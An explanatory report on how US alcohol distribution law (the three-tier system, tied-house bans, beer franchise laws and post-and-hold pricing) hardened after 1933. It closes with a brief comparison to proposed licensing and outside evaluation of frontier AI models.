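# How Regulatory Regimes Harden: Alcohol Distribution Law as a Warning for AI Licensing

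## What is the three-tier system, and what does it mean for regulation to harden?

The three-tier system is the set of state laws that governs how beer, wine and spirits are sold in most of the United States. Producers sell to wholesalers, wholesalers sell to retailers, and only retailers sell to the public. States began writing these laws in 1933, when national Prohibition ended, and aimed them mainly at brewer-owned saloons. GuildSomm's *A Brief History of the Three-Tier System in America*, written for wine professionals, concludes that the system still works as its designers intended and that "everything else has changed."

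Governments are deciding whether AI developers should need a licence, or an outside assessment, before they release powerful models. Alcohol law offers more than ninety years of evidence on what can happen to a licensing regime after the emergency that produced it has passed.

### One bottle of beer

Virginia is a good example because its code spells out each step. Section 4.1-206.1 of the Code of Virginia, *Manufacturer licenses*, lets a small brewery sell a bottle of its ale to a licensed wholesaler, or to a buyer outside the state for resale there. The brewery may also sell its own brands at its taproom if it brews on site at least 20 percent of the beer drunk there. It may not sell the bottle to a restaurant across town, except by a roundabout route that opened in 2025.

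So the bottle goes to a wholesaler. The Code of Virginia's § 4.1-206.2, *Wholesale licenses*, lets the wholesaler buy beer and resell it to retailers or other wholesalers. Under § 4.1-310.1, *Delivery of wine or beer to retail licensee*, the beer must be unloaded at the wholesaler's premises, stay there for at least four hours and be recorded in the wholesaler's inventory before it goes to a shop or bar. A brewer therefore cannot deliver beer straight to a retailer and send only the invoice through a wholesaler.

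The restaurant, in turn, may buy beer for resale only from a licensed wholesaler. Breaking this rule, § 4.1-326 of the Code of Virginia, is a Class 1 misdemeanour, the most serious kind in the state. A retailer on the brewery's site or next door to it can qualify for an exception.

The system restricts ownership as well as sales. The Code of Virginia's § 4.1-215, *Limitation on manufacturers, bottlers, and wholesalers*, bars the state from granting a retail licence to a producer or wholesaler, to its officers and directors, or to a company under common control with it, subject to listed exemptions. The next section, § 4.1-216, *Further limitations*, generally forbids producers and wholesalers from holding a stake in a retailer or giving it money, furniture or equipment.

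The law is looser between brewers and wholesalers. A brewery may help a new owner buy an existing wholesaler, but if it invests equity, it must be a limited partner and take its money back within eight years. If the new owner defaults, the brewery may run the business for at most 180 days before transferring it. If a natural disaster shuts a wholesaler down, the brewery may supply that wholesaler's retailers directly for up to thirty days.

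Virginia's legislature stated its reasons in § 4.1-215. It wanted to stop suppliers from dominating local markets through vertical integration, where one firm controls successive stages of a trade. It also wanted to prevent the excessive sales that come from "overly aggressive marketing techniques."

### Tied houses, Prohibition and Repeal

Both reasons describe the tied house, which the Wisconsin Legislature (2024) defines as a bar, pub, tavern or restaurant that a manufacturer owns or controls. Arian (2026), in *Tied House Primer*, told Vermont legislators that large producers before Prohibition also tied retailers by giving them cheap loans, free draught equipment and payments in return for favourable or exclusive treatment. This reduced drinkers' choice and gave retailers a strong incentive to oversell. Arian was arguing for keeping Vermont's ban, but this account of the old practice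 is standard.

Reformers blamed saloons for much urban misery and eventually won a national ban. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, the states ratified it in 1919, and it took effect in 1920, according to Groom's *Some Things Don't Age Well*. It outlawed the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor, which the accompanying Volstead Act defined as anything above 0.5% alcohol. Criminal gangs took over much of the supply, from production to illegal bars.

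The first section of the Twenty-first Amendment repealed Prohibition on December 5, 1933, according to Annenberg Classroom's *21st Amendment*. The second section prohibits bringing liquor into a state for delivery or use there "in violation of the laws thereof." It contains nothing about tiers or wholesalers, but it gives federal constitutional backing to whatever alcohol laws a state passes. Congress had considered keeping a share of the power. The Heritage Foundation's *Repeal of Prohibition* describes a draft clause that would have let Congress as well as the states regulate drinking on the premises where liquor was sold. Members dropped it because they thought saloons were the states' business.

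Courts have been deciding how far section 2 reaches ever since. According to the Constitution Annotated's *Twenty-First Amendment* (2022), the Supreme Court at first let states discriminate against out-of-state liquor almost at will, but later withdrew much of that freedom. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let in-state wineries ship wine to customers but denied out-of-state wineries the same right. It also affirmed that a state may require three tiers. A state can therefore choose the structure but cannot use it simply to favour its own producers.

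No federal law requires a state to have three tiers. The Treasury Department's *Competition in the Markets for Beer, Wine, and Spirits* (2022) notes, for instance, that California lets suppliers own their in-state distributor or do without one. Independent retailers, responding in Beverage Dynamics (2022), agreed that the system "is not a federal creation". But they objected to the report's suggestion that legislatures might weigh the system's benefits against its costs, saying that states already do.

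A federal tied-house rule dating from 1935 restricts the inducements a supplier may use to make a retailer exclude rival brands. According to the *General Trade Practices FAQs* from TTB, the federal alcohol bureau, the rule applies to beer only where the state has a similar one, and does not apply where state law expressly permits the practice.

### Control states and licence states

States also differ in who sells the alcohol. In a licence state, private firms make all wholesale and retail sales under licence, while in a control state the government sells some of the alcohol. NABCA, the association of control jurisdictions, counts seventeen control states and local jurisdictions in four others, and estimates that together they hold about a quarter of the national population. All of them control wholesale sales of spirits. Thirteen also control retail sales of bottles to take home, through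 government shops or appointed agents.

The label often fits one drink and not another. Beer in Virginia passes through private companies, as the bottle of ale did, but a Virginia distiller who wants to sell whiskey in the state must sell it to the state's alcohol board. The board fills both the wholesale and retail tiers, and it sells the whiskey to the public through its own shops, which number 401 according to Virginia ABC's *Annual Comprehensive Financial Report for Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 2025* (2025).

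### Hardening, capture, rent and lock-in

Regulation hardens when its rules become difficult to change even after the original reasons for them weaken. Texas is one example. The state's Sunset Advisory Commission periodically reviews agencies and recommends reforms to the legislature. Its *Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission Staff Report* (2018) found that Texas in many ways still regulated alcohol "as if it were 1935." A review twelve years earlier had found that both the agency and the state's alcohol code seriously needed modernising, and the staff saw little improvement since.

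A hardened rule can still be amended often. The note at the foot of Virginia's § 4.1-215 lists legislation from sixteen different years between 1978 and 2026, but the section's general ban has stayed in place. Several of the exemptions are very specific. One covers a single out-of-state winery that shares an owner with a single Virginia restaurant. Another, in § 4.1-216, permits royalties to a preservation body whose historic community has at least 50 significant eighteenth-century buildings, a description that fits Colonial Williamsburg. Section 4.1-215 also requires its exceptions to be read narrowly, to protect the general ban.

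Capture means steering regulation towards the interests of a regulated or licensed group and away from its public purpose. Tennessee used to grant new liquor-shop licences only to people who had lived in the state for two years, which spared existing shops some competition. When the rule reached the Supreme Court in 2019, a trade association of Tennessee liquor shops defended it. The Court found that the rule's main effect was protectionist and that it had "at best a highly attenuated relationship to public health or safety" (quoted in the Constitution Annotated). The judgment does not establish that shop owners procured the rule, but fighting to keep it was also a form of steering.

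Rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, and here a legal restriction creates it. Suppose a rule lets wholesalers charge $22 for a case that would sell for $20 under competition, and their costs stay the same. The extra $2 is rent. Some defenders of the three tiers value high prices because they discourage drinking. The Treasury Department answers that a state could get the same effect from a tax, and the $2 would then go to the public.

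Lock-in occurs when so many investments and rules depend on an arrangement that leaving it costs more than staying, even if nobody starting from scratch would choose it. Lobbying often accompanies lock-in but isn't necessary for it. Virginia's roundabout solution for small brewers looks like an example. Many of them wanted to reach bars and shops without using a private wholesaler. A 2023 law let them do this by creating another wholesaler, a nonprofit company inside the state's agriculture department, which may handle up to 500 barrels a year for each brewery.

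*Annual Report on the Activities of the Virginia Beer Distribution Company* (Guthrie, 2025) describes how the company takes out wholesale licences for locations at the breweries, charges a fee of 3 or 4 percent and pays the wholesale tax. The Augusta Free Press reported that the brewers deliver the beer themselves. Virginia's four-hour rule exempts the equivalent company for wine but not the beer company.

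Supporters presented all this as a way to uphold the three-tier system, according to Good Beer Hunting. In 2025 the company moved 182 barrels, worth about $104,000 (Virginia Beer Distribution Company minutes, 2026).

Lock-in could explain why Virginia built a wholesaler for brewers who wanted to do without one. The state's licences, taxes and exclusive sales territories all assume that a wholesaler exists, so adding one may have been easier than rewriting the rest. Political influence could explain the design just as well, since private wholesalers hold two of the five seats on the company's board and the appointing body must consider their trade association's nominees for those seats. The public record does not show how much each contributed.

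Hardening is also called ossification, a term that in American administrative law refers more narrowly to slow rulemaking by agencies. An agency that wants to issue a regulation usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and assemble a record that will survive a lawsuit. This can take years, and some agencies respond by issuing informal guidance or leaving old regulations alone. Lighter procedure might fix that problem, but it would do little for the three tiers, because their main rules are statutes, such as § 4.1-215, which agencies cannot repeal.

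### Three separate failures

People who complain that a regime has hardened often treat three complaints as one: that nobody can change the rule, that it serves a licensed group, and that it no longer serves safety. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Section 2 of the Twenty-first Amendment is among the hardest American laws to change, because changing it would take another constitutional amendment. But it doesn't guarantee wholesalers an income, and states can use the power it gives them to protect public health. Tennessee's residency rule, by contrast, favoured existing shops and had little to do with safety, but a single lawsuit removed it.

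Other rules may simply impose burdens that outweigh their benefits. The Treasury Department lists federal limits on bottle sizes among the requirements that may burden small producers without a matching benefit to health or competition. No licensed group obviously depends on these limits for income, and the alcohol bureau can amend them through ordinary rulemaking. A rule could also enrich wholesalers and reduce drinking by raising prices, so calling it captured would not show that it had stopped protecting people.

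The distinction matters for remedies. An expiry date forces a fresh vote on a rule, but a well-organised group may win that vote. Even without the group's influence, legislators would need evidence about harm to judge whether the rule works, and somebody has to collect it.

### AI licensing and outside evaluation

AI licensing means any rule that requires permission from a public authority to develop or release an AI model. Laws and proposals usually target frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Many identify them by a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rule applies. In outside evaluation, which can exist with or without licensing, someone other than the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or checks whether the company manages its risks adequately. In one design, the government licenses private bodies,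 called independent verification organizations, to make that assessment.

AI licensing could harden in much the same way as alcohol regulation. If the law requires an assessment, the assessors who earn fees from it have a reason to defend the requirement whether or not it catches anything. Large developers may spend heavily to meet one set of tests and then resist a better set, particularly if newcomers struggle with the old one. A compute threshold can stay in a statute while engineers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

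The comparison has limits. A beer wholesaler buys and resells a product, often holds exclusive rights to a brand in its territory, and in many states is protected by a franchise law that makes it hard for the brewer to switch wholesalers. An AI evaluator sells a judgement and need not acquire any such rights. The hazard also changes faster in AI. Beer is much the same drink it was in 1933, whereas a test written for one generation of AI models may be of little use for the next. An AI rule could therefore stop serving its purpose well before it hardens.

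## How did the rules of 1933 come about, and what were they meant to prevent?

States regulated saloons closely long before Prohibition. Byse's *Alcoholic Beverage Control Before Repeal* lists bans on Sunday sales, gambling, serving minors and drunkards, and, less often, curtains that hid the bar from the street. Some laws let people harmed by a drunken customer sue the saloonkeeper. Licensing was often muddled. In New Jersey, six kinds of body could grant a liquor licence.

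The old laws dealt almost entirely with the saloonkeeper's behaviour towards customers. De Ganahl, a federal enforcement official, noted in *Trade Practice and Price Control in the Alcoholic Beverage Industry* (1940) that they did not try to regulate dealings between the saloonkeeper and the supplier. Large brewers and distillers used that gap to create tied houses, and the independent tavernkeeper, who had answered to local law and opinion, disappeared.

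Reformers in 1933 wanted to close the gap, but they also worried about saloon owners, who had corrupted local politics to protect their trade, and bootleggers, who would not give up their businesses just because liquor was legal. The Treasury also wanted money. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, said that "liquor was legalized primarily as a revenue feature", according to TIME's *Liquor Milestone* (1933).

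These aims conflicted. A high tax raises money and discourages drinking, but it also gives a bigger advantage to bootleggers, who don't pay it. TIME described Congress's task as setting liquor taxes high enough to replace lapsed emergency taxes and low enough to make bootlegging unprofitable. The taxes quickly raised money, about $375 million for the federal government in 1934. But bootlegging continued, and at the end of the decade federal agents were still destroying about 12,000 illegal stills a year.

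### Rockefeller's blueprint

The best-known plan for regulating alcohol after Prohibition came from a study that John D. Rockefeller Jr. commissioned from Raymond Fosdick, a lawyer, and Albert Scott, an engineer. In *Toward Liquor Control*, Fosdick and Scott (1933) traced nearly all the harms of the liquor trade to retail selling. They argued that a shopkeeper who lives by selling liquor will always look for ways around rules that limit sales, so they wanted the state to take over the shops.

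Under the "authority plan", a State Alcohol Control Authority would run every shop that sold bottles of spirits, fortified wine or beer stronger than 3.2 percent alcohol by weight. Its clerks would earn salaries that did not depend on sales. Private businesses could get permits to sell beer and ordinary wine, but nobody could sell spirits by the glass. Distilling and brewing would stay private.

Because the Authority would own its stock, it could change prices whenever it liked. Fosdick and Scott contrasted this with a new Rhode Island law that let a licensing board fix wholesale prices for private dealers. Dealers with full warehouses would make unearned profits if the board raised prices and lose money if it cut them. Fosdick and Scott expected either change to bring lawsuits and a permanent fight that would draw in the legislature.

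Under the plan, the governor would appoint the Authority's three full-time directors for overlapping nine-year terms and could remove them only for cause. The directors would approve their own budget. Profits would go to the state treasury without being earmarked for hospitals, pensions or temperance education, so that the Authority could set prices without worrying about funding those services.

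Critics of state monopolies usually pointed to South Carolina, which had run one from 1892 to 1906. Fosdick and Scott replied that South Carolina had monopolised the wrong part of the trade. The state took over wholesaling, but the local dispensers who sold to the public earned more when they sold more, and politicians handed out the jobs. In its last five years, the state's liquor board tolerated illegal bars as long as they bought their liquor from the state.

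Fosdick and Scott also gave a reason to decide quickly. In 1933 the states had no legal liquor dealers to compensate and no retail associations to fight. Licensing a private trade would create a business that would "seek in its own protection to thwart every limitation and block every change." An Authority could close an unwanted shop by signing an order, while a private owner would fight to keep a livelihood. This warning, written before the new trade existed, was mainly about retailers, but it describes hardening well.

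Fosdick and Scott were less alert to the same danger in their own plan. One of their arguments for a public monopoly was that no state or nation had abandoned one in the previous 25 years. This may show that monopolies worked, but it may also mean they were hard to get rid of. Fosdick and Scott did admit that politicians and "fixers" would try to gain control of the Authority. They relied on a simple organisation and an alert public to prevent this.

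They expected many states to license private sellers anyway, so they set out a second-best plan. Laura Napoli, a lawyer, summarises it in an essay in the Center for Alcohol Policy's *2011 National Essay Contest Winners* (2011). A single state board would issue all licences, with separate ones for bars and shops and for different types of drink. The board would limit the number of outlets and could restrict their hours, advertising and sales methods. Communities could vote to stay dry.

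### Does the book call for three tiers?

Defenders of the three-tier system still quote *Toward Liquor Control*. The Minnesota Beer Wholesalers Association's *Tied House Laws*, for example, cites the book's complaint that the absentee manufacturer "knew nothing and cared nothing about the community." Critics answer that the book never mentions three tiers.

The critics are right about the plan that Fosdick and Scott preferred, which contains no compulsory wholesaler. Under this plan, the Authority would buy its supplies directly from manufacturers. Fosdick and Scott thought hotels and restaurants with permits for beer and wine should also be able to buy directly from producers, provided they reported their purchases. Napoli's summary of the licensing plan does not include a compulsory wholesaler either. She credits the book with a "tiered approach", but by this she means stricter rules for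 stronger drinks.

The book is therefore good evidence that reformers wanted to keep producers out of saloons, but it gives little support to the idea that they thought this required a private wholesaler between the two.

### The emergency codes

Repeal came faster than Congress expected. Both houses approved the Twenty-first Amendment in February 1933. In April, states gained the power to legalise beer of 3.2 percent alcohol (Poelmans, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *Estimates of employment gains attributable to beer legalization in spring 1933*). Utah completed ratification on December 5, when Congress was not in session and no adequate federal law was ready.

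The Roosevelt administration turned to the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law passed in June 1933 that allowed the president to approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. O'Neill, who had worked on federal liquor control for two decades, writes in *Federal Activity in Alcoholic Beverage Control* that brewers already had a voluntary code and that the president imposed codes on distillers, winemakers, importers, wholesalers and rectifiers (firms that blend or refine spirits). Retailers had no code. All six codes were in place by December 27.

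Roosevelt created the Federal Alcohol Control Administration by executive order on December 4, the day before Repeal, to run the codes. Three of its five officers formed the first quorum in a hotel lobby. TIME quoted the agency's director, Joseph Choate, telling reporters that he was "an ignoramus, almost lost in the complications of a big job". Distillers had no part in drafting their code, and most of them hated it.

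The codes banned misleading labels, bribes and many kinds of gift to retailers. They required sellers to post their prices and keep to them. Every branch except brewing needed federal permits, which kept out people with criminal records. The regulated firms also did some of the policing themselves, since each industry elected a "code authority" to investigate violations. The federal agency imposed the penalties.

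De Ganahl traced these rules to the fear that tied houses would return and to a general New Deal campaign, unrelated to alcohol, against secret discounts and rebates. The same ban could serve both purposes. A free bar counter from a brewer might tie a saloon to that brewer, and it also undercut rival brewers who charged full price. Firms that disliked price competition therefore had their own reason to support rules that reformers wanted to promote temperance.

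The distillers' code went further and restricted entry to the industry. It reserved permits for distilleries already existing or under construction, unless a hearing found that the country needed more. There was some reason to fear a glut, since those plants could in theory make more than 270 million gallons a year, while Americans bought a little over 40 million gallons of taxed spirits in 1934. By September of that year the agency had turned down about a hundred applications.

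Critics said the restriction fostered monopoly. The agency held a public hearing in March 1935 and removed it in April, about sixteen months after it took effect. The agency conceded that the provisions had "to some extent outlived their usefulness" and had unfairly shut out people in states that had only recently legalised liquor. Removing the restriction was probably easier because an agency could amend a code after a hearing, without waiting for a legislature.

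### From *Schechter* to the 1935 Act

The codes were expected to last only until Congress replaced them at its next session, according to a House committee report reprinted in the Federal Alcohol Control Administration's *Legislative History of the Federal Alcohol Administration Act* (1935). Congress left them in place instead, and they ended on May 27, 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the code system in *Schechter Poultry Corporation v. United States*.

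The House held hearings in June, and Roosevelt signed the Federal Alcohol Administration Act on August 29. The Act made most of the codes' system of control permanent. Distillers, winemakers, rectifiers, importers and wholesalers needed a federal permit, which had no expiry date. Most firms that held permits under the codes were entitled to new ones. Wholesalers were not, because the agency had given them only temporary permits, without the usual investigation.

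The Act also prohibited exclusive deals with retailers, tied-house inducements, commercial bribery and sales on consignment, in which the buyer can return unsold stock. But Congress dropped price posting, production limits and the code authorities, so federal law lost most of the rules that openly restrained competition between firms.

### How much did Washington impose?

In *The Rebirth of Brewing and Distilling in the United States in 1933*, the historian Kerr (2005) argues that the Roosevelt administration used the Recovery Act to impose the three-tier system, after rejecting government ownership of distilling. The Act's codes give this argument some support. They treated producers and wholesalers as separate industries, and all but the importers' code prohibited stakes in bars. De Ganahl also described the codes as a pattern for the state and federal laws that followed.

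But "impose" is too strong. De Ganahl's survey of the practices banned by the codes does not list a producer owning a wholesaler. The table below draws on that survey and compares the codes with what came next.

| Subject | Federal codes, 1933–35 | Federal Act, 1935 | State laws by 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's stake in a bar | Ban in all but the importers' code | Ban only if the stake leads the bar to exclude rival products | Restrictions in 42 states and the District of Columbia |
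| Producer's stake in a bottle shop | No ban | Same rule as for bars | Restrictions in some states |
| Producer's stake in a wholesaler | No ban listed | No general ban | Ban in many states |
| Price posting | Compulsory | Not included | Compulsory in some states |

The 1935 Act is even harder to read as a three-tier law. The House committee explained that a distiller's permit under the bill would also let the distiller sell its own goods in interstate trade "at wholesale or retail". De Ganahl thought a producer could own a retailer outright without breaking the Act's tied-house rule, because it would not need to induce a shop it already owned, though partial ownership might break the rule.

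The separation between producers and wholesalers came from the states. Even a ban on owning a wholesaler is weaker than Virginia's present rule that restaurants must generally buy from one. So Kerr's argument better explains where the states found a model than who made it compulsory.

### What the states chose and what they rejected

Some states acted before Repeal was complete. New York City had a beer control board by May 1933, and Rhode Island passed its price-fixing law that year. Others took longer, such as Utah, which created its state monopoly two years after *Toward Liquor Control* appeared. Byse found no uniform pattern, as some states kept prohibition while others chose a monopoly or licensing.

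Washington debated government ownership of distilling but did not adopt it, and few states adopted the authority plan in full, although several took over part of the trade. Licensing was familiar because American governments had used it to control liquor retailers since colonial times, and it did not require a state to fund a chain of shops. These advantages may explain its appeal better than any finding that it worked, since reformers blamed the old licensing system for many of the saloon's abuses.

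States also disagreed about details. By 1940 some required retailers to pay suppliers in cash, while others allowed ninety days' credit. In May 1937 Massachusetts ordered brewers and distillers to stop lending signs to bars and shops, after learning that brewers had lent signs worth more than $250,000. The state reversed the order within four weeks.

### What dates from the emergency

"Emergency-era" accurately describes the codes, which the administration put together in a few months to cover a gap in the law. It fits the 1935 Act less well. Congress passed the Act in a hurry after *Schechter*, but it had hearings and eighteen months of experience to draw on, and it chose which emergency rules to keep.

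The label only partly fits the state systems. Many states set up their licensing boards, monopolies and first tied-house laws between 1933 and 1935, but officials were still working out the rules on signs, gifts and credit several years later. Price posting began in the federal codes as a way to regulate competition, part of a general campaign against secret discounts. It lapsed with the codes, but some states required it on their own authority. In 1936 an Oregon court upheld one such rule, which made wholesalers file their prices and keep to them. The court justified the rule on grounds specific to alcohol, reasoning that it would stop wholesalers from secretly giving retailers financial help and so gaining control of them.

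O'Neill observed in 1940, referring to government control of the liquor industry, that "seldom has there been any tendency to relax a control." Wholesalers still had little power at the time. According to de Ganahl, producers largely dictated wholesalers' policies and bypassed them by sending salesmen directly to retailers. The laws that protect wholesalers from their suppliers came later.

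## How did wholesalers gain legal protection from their own suppliers?

In 1940 producers largely dictated terms to wholesalers. Franchise laws now restrict when a producer may end or change its contract with a wholesaler. In 2022 the Treasury Department found that only Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia had no franchise law affecting brewers. At least 22 states had one for wine, and about a dozen had one for spirits.

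The tied-house rules of the 1930s stop a brewer from controlling a bar. Franchise laws protect wholesalers from being dismissed by a brewer, even though many states require the brewer to use a wholesaler.

*Beer Franchise Law Summary* (Sorini, 2019) describes a typical beer franchise law. Sorini served as counsel to the Brewers Association, a trade body for small brewers, and wrote the summary for its members. The law usually covers informal deals, so a brewer's first shipment starts a protected relationship. To end it, the brewer must prove "good cause", which usually means a significant breach of a reasonable contract term. The wholesaler gets notice, commonly 60 or 90 days, and a chance to fix the problem. A brewer that ends the contract unfairly generally owes "reasonable compensation". Any clause in which the wholesaler gives up these rights is void.

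### Leaving a wholesaler in North Carolina

Under the North Carolina General Statutes' *Beer Franchise Law*, which dates from 1989, a small brewer can enter a franchise agreement without signing anything. If a brewery in Asheville that sells 10,000 barrels a year agrees over the phone to supply a local wholesaler, a franchise agreement exists as soon as the brewery accepts an order.

Before shipping any beer, the brewery must tell the state's alcohol commission which brands the wholesaler will sell and in what territory. The brewery cannot appoint a second wholesaler for the same brand in that territory. Beers that share a trade name count as one brand, so the brewery can't try out a competing wholesaler by giving it a new pale ale with the same trade name.

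Two years later, the brewery decides that the wholesaler is neglecting its beer. Because the brewery sells fewer than 25,000 barrels a year, it can leave the wholesaler without good cause. It sends a written notice, and the right to distribute the beer returns to the brewery five business days after confirmed receipt.

The brewery must then pay fair market value for that right, which the statute defines as "the highest dollar amount" that a willing buyer and seller would agree on. If another wholesaler would pay $200,000, the brewery owes about that much, even if it originally gave the right away for free. Leaving a wholesaler costs more as the beer becomes more popular, even if the brewery's own advertising made it popular. A new wholesaler might cover the payment, but then the brewery can choose only among firms that can afford it.

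Leaving a wholesaler gets much harder once the brewery reaches 25,000 barrels, because the brewery then needs good cause. This means the wholesaler has broken contract terms that are "reasonable, material, not unconscionable". The brewery must also have treated similar wholesalers alike. In a dispute, "the burden is on the supplier to establish that good cause exists". A brewery could reach the limit immediately by selling a stake to a larger brewer, because the beer of any producer that owns at least 5 percent of the brewery counts towards the 25,000 barrels.

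The brewery must give at least 90 days' notice, with specific reasons, before dropping a wholesaler. If the problem can be corrected and the wholesaler does so within 45 days, the notice is void. A wholesaler could apparently neglect a beer for a year and still keep the right to distribute it by improving within those 45 days.

Some reasons never count as good cause for ending the agreement, including the brewery's wish to consolidate its territories and the wholesaler's decision to take on a competing brewer. A new owner of the brewery inherits the agreement with the wholesaler. The brewery can end the agreement immediately in a few serious cases, such as fraud, insolvency or failure to pay.

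If the brewery leaves without good cause, the wholesaler can ask a court to stop it, or claim the value of its business in that beer. The brewery can't contract out of these rules, because the statute's terms "may not be altered by the parties". The wholesaler's owner can also pass the business to a spouse, child, niece or nephew without the brewery's consent, so the owner's retirement need not end the arrangement.

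The 25,000-barrel threshold affects bargaining between breweries and wholesalers. One interviewee told The Daily Tar Heel (2016) that wholesalers know when a brewery has reached it and negotiate differently. A critic quoted by the newspaper said that a brewery signing with a wholesaler at that volume signs "for life", which is an exaggeration because the brewery can still leave for good cause.

Virginia's procedure can also favour the wholesaler because it takes time. Under § 4.1-506 of the Code of Virginia, *Notice of intent to terminate*, either side can take a dispute to the state's alcohol board. The contract generally stays in force unless the board finds good cause, so the wholesaler can keep selling the beer during the case.

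North Carolina's legislature gave eleven purposes for its law, including preserving wholesalers' investments and maintaining a "sound, stable and viable three-tier system". None mentions drunkenness or public health, although Sorini notes that franchise laws elsewhere also cite temperance. Separating producers from retailers was a means of protecting the public in 1933, but this law makes keeping the three tiers a purpose in its own right.

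### When the laws arrived

According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, Sorini said that most states did not pass franchise laws until the 1980s and that "the system worked fine for 50 years before franchise".

Legal protection for beer wholesalers began earlier. Maryland adopted a Beer Franchise Fair Dealing Act in about 1974. The Laws of Minnesota (1977) include a good-cause rule and a ban on appointing two wholesalers in one territory. Virginia enacted its good-cause rule (Code of Virginia § 4.1-505, *Cancellation*) in 1978. *Franchise Termination Laws, Craft Brewery Entry and Growth* (Burgdorf, 2021) dates the first beer franchise laws to the 1960s and 1970s. The Brewers Association also places them in the 1970s, when large brewers were becoming dominant.

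Sorini was talking about alcohol franchise laws in general, and three early beer laws are not enough to establish when most states acted. North Carolina did not act until 1989. Sorini is still right that states ran three-tier systems for decades before they gave wholesalers this kind of protection, so it was not part of the response to the emergency of 1933.

The early laws also expanded. Minnesota soon required brewers that left a wholesaler without good cause to pay for its lost business, including goodwill (Minnesota Statutes, *Beer Brewers and Wholesalers*, 1978). The North Carolina General Assembly originally listed three things that could never be good cause. The North Carolina General Statutes still had the same three in 2005, but the list now has seven.

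Some additions dealt with real abuses. Tharrington Smith, a North Carolina law firm, describes brewers withdrawing money from wholesalers' bank accounts even when the two sides disagreed about how much the wholesaler owed. The state banned this in 2012.

Wholesalers have also helped negotiate the terms of their own protection. Brewbound's *North Carolina Brewers, Wholesalers Reach Franchise Law Reform Compromise* describes a deal that let breweries making fewer than 100,000 barrels sell their beer at up to three outlets besides the brewery. The good-cause requirement still applied to breweries making more than 25,000 barrels.

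### Territories, posted prices and warehouses

North Carolina's ban on a second wholesaler gives each wholesaler an exclusive territory for a brand. The wholesaler may not deliver the brand to shops outside that territory. A bar that thinks the wholesaler charges too much for a beer usually has to buy a different one. Wholesalers still compete, but mainly by selling rival brands.

Brewers sometimes choose to give wholesalers exclusive territories. Burgdorf cites research on how Coors used them to encourage wholesalers to invest in its beer. A wholesaler has more reason to promote a brand when a neighbouring firm can't pick up the extra sales. A brewer can later change territories it chose to grant, but a legal requirement takes away that choice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has argued that compulsory territories stop suppliers from combining areas to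 save money, and that they keep new wholesalers out of places where demand is growing.

In return, North Carolina requires the wholesaler to serve every retailer in its territory without discrimination, which may help small or remote shops.

An exclusive territory and a franchise law strengthen each other. The territory keeps other wholesalers from selling the brand there, and the franchise law makes it hard for the brewer to replace its current wholesaler. The FTC has argued that the threat of replacement keeps a wholesaler's prices down.

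Post-and-hold rules protect wholesalers from one another. A wholesaler files its prices with the state, which lets competitors see them, and must charge those prices for a set period. The state neither sets the prices nor checks that they are reasonable. The Treasury Department's table for 2020 shows 18 states with such a rule for at least one type of drink. The holding period ranged from seven days in Indiana to 360 days for beer in Tennessee.

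Some states, including Connecticut, add a short window in which wholesalers may match a competitor's lowest price but not beat it. Suppose two wholesalers there sell the same vodka, and each could make a profit at $180 a case. One posts $220. The other could post $200 to win customers, but the first would see the filing and match it. Both would then have to charge $200 for thirty days, and neither would gain any business from the cut. So the second wholesaler may as well post $220 too, and the two firms never have to speak to each other. The Treasury Department concluded that these rules "effectively mimic agreements between rivals to fix prices", and most of the studies it cites find that they raise prices.

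Post-and-hold rules are generally older than franchise laws, since some states required price posting in the 1930s. Wholesalers therefore gained their protections at different times and for different reasons.

At-rest rules require goods to stop physically at a wholesaler's premises, as Virginia's four-hour rule does for beer. The stop creates an inventory record that tax inspectors can check. Wholesalers also need a building to comply, which raises the cost of starting up. Unlike a franchise law, which protects a particular wholesaler's contract, an at-rest rule preserves the need for a wholesaler's warehouse.

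### The wholesalers' case

Wholesalers have a serious argument for protection. They pay for warehouses, equipment, staff and advertising before they know how long they will keep a brand. Without a franchise law, a brewer could let a wholesaler build a local market and then give that market to someone else. Burgdorf quotes a trade group that calls this "usurping" the wholesaler's investment.

Consolidation among brewers made it harder for a wholesaler to replace a leading brand it had lost. By the late 1970s, the country had only 89 breweries, according to the Treasury Department.

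Large suppliers still move their brands between wholesalers. Constellation Brands, which sells Corona and Modelo in the United States, has forced several California wholesalers to sell the rights to its beer, according to Brewbound's *Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction Against Constellation Brands’ Termination of Olympic Eagle*. California has no strict good-cause rule. In Washington State, a judge used a franchise law to stop Constellation from leaving a wholesaler called Olympic Eagle. A federal appeals court lifted the order in July 2023 because it thought the wholesaler was unlikely to win, as Brewbound's *Appeals Court Vacates Prelim Injunction Blocking Constellation’s Olympic Eagle Termination* reports. Olympic Eagle also sold Anheuser-Busch beers, wine and spirits, so it would still have had products to sell after losing Constellation.

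Wholesalers also say that franchise laws help small brewers. A big brewer might threaten to drop any wholesaler that took on a new rival's beer, and the laws weaken that threat. This argument is plausible. In 2016 the Justice Department alleged that Anheuser-Busch InBev, the country's largest brewer, used its contracts to discourage independent wholesalers from selling competing beer.

Burgdorf, an economist at the department, tested whether franchise laws helped new brewers by comparing states that adopted them at different times between 1980 and 2016. Craft breweries, the small independent firms that began to spread in the 1980s, opened less often and grew more slowly after a state passed a law. The effect mainly occurred in states that restricted brewers from delivering their own beer. States such as Minnesota and Virginia already had laws when the data began, so they offer no before-and-after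 comparison. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that franchise laws help small brewers on balance.

### How large wholesalers have become

Whether suppliers or wholesalers have more power now depends on the firms involved. In wine and spirits, the largest wholesalers are national businesses. The Treasury Department reported that Southern Glazer's operated in 44 states and Republic National Distributing Company in more than 35. Southern Glazer's had $26 billion in revenue in 2023 and distributes one in three bottles of wine and spirits in the country (Durbin, 2026, *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's*).

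The Treasury Department found that wholesalers were much more fragmented in states with franchise laws than in states where suppliers could switch wholesalers freely. The laws can protect small wholesalers as well as large ones, so they did not simply cause wholesalers' growth.

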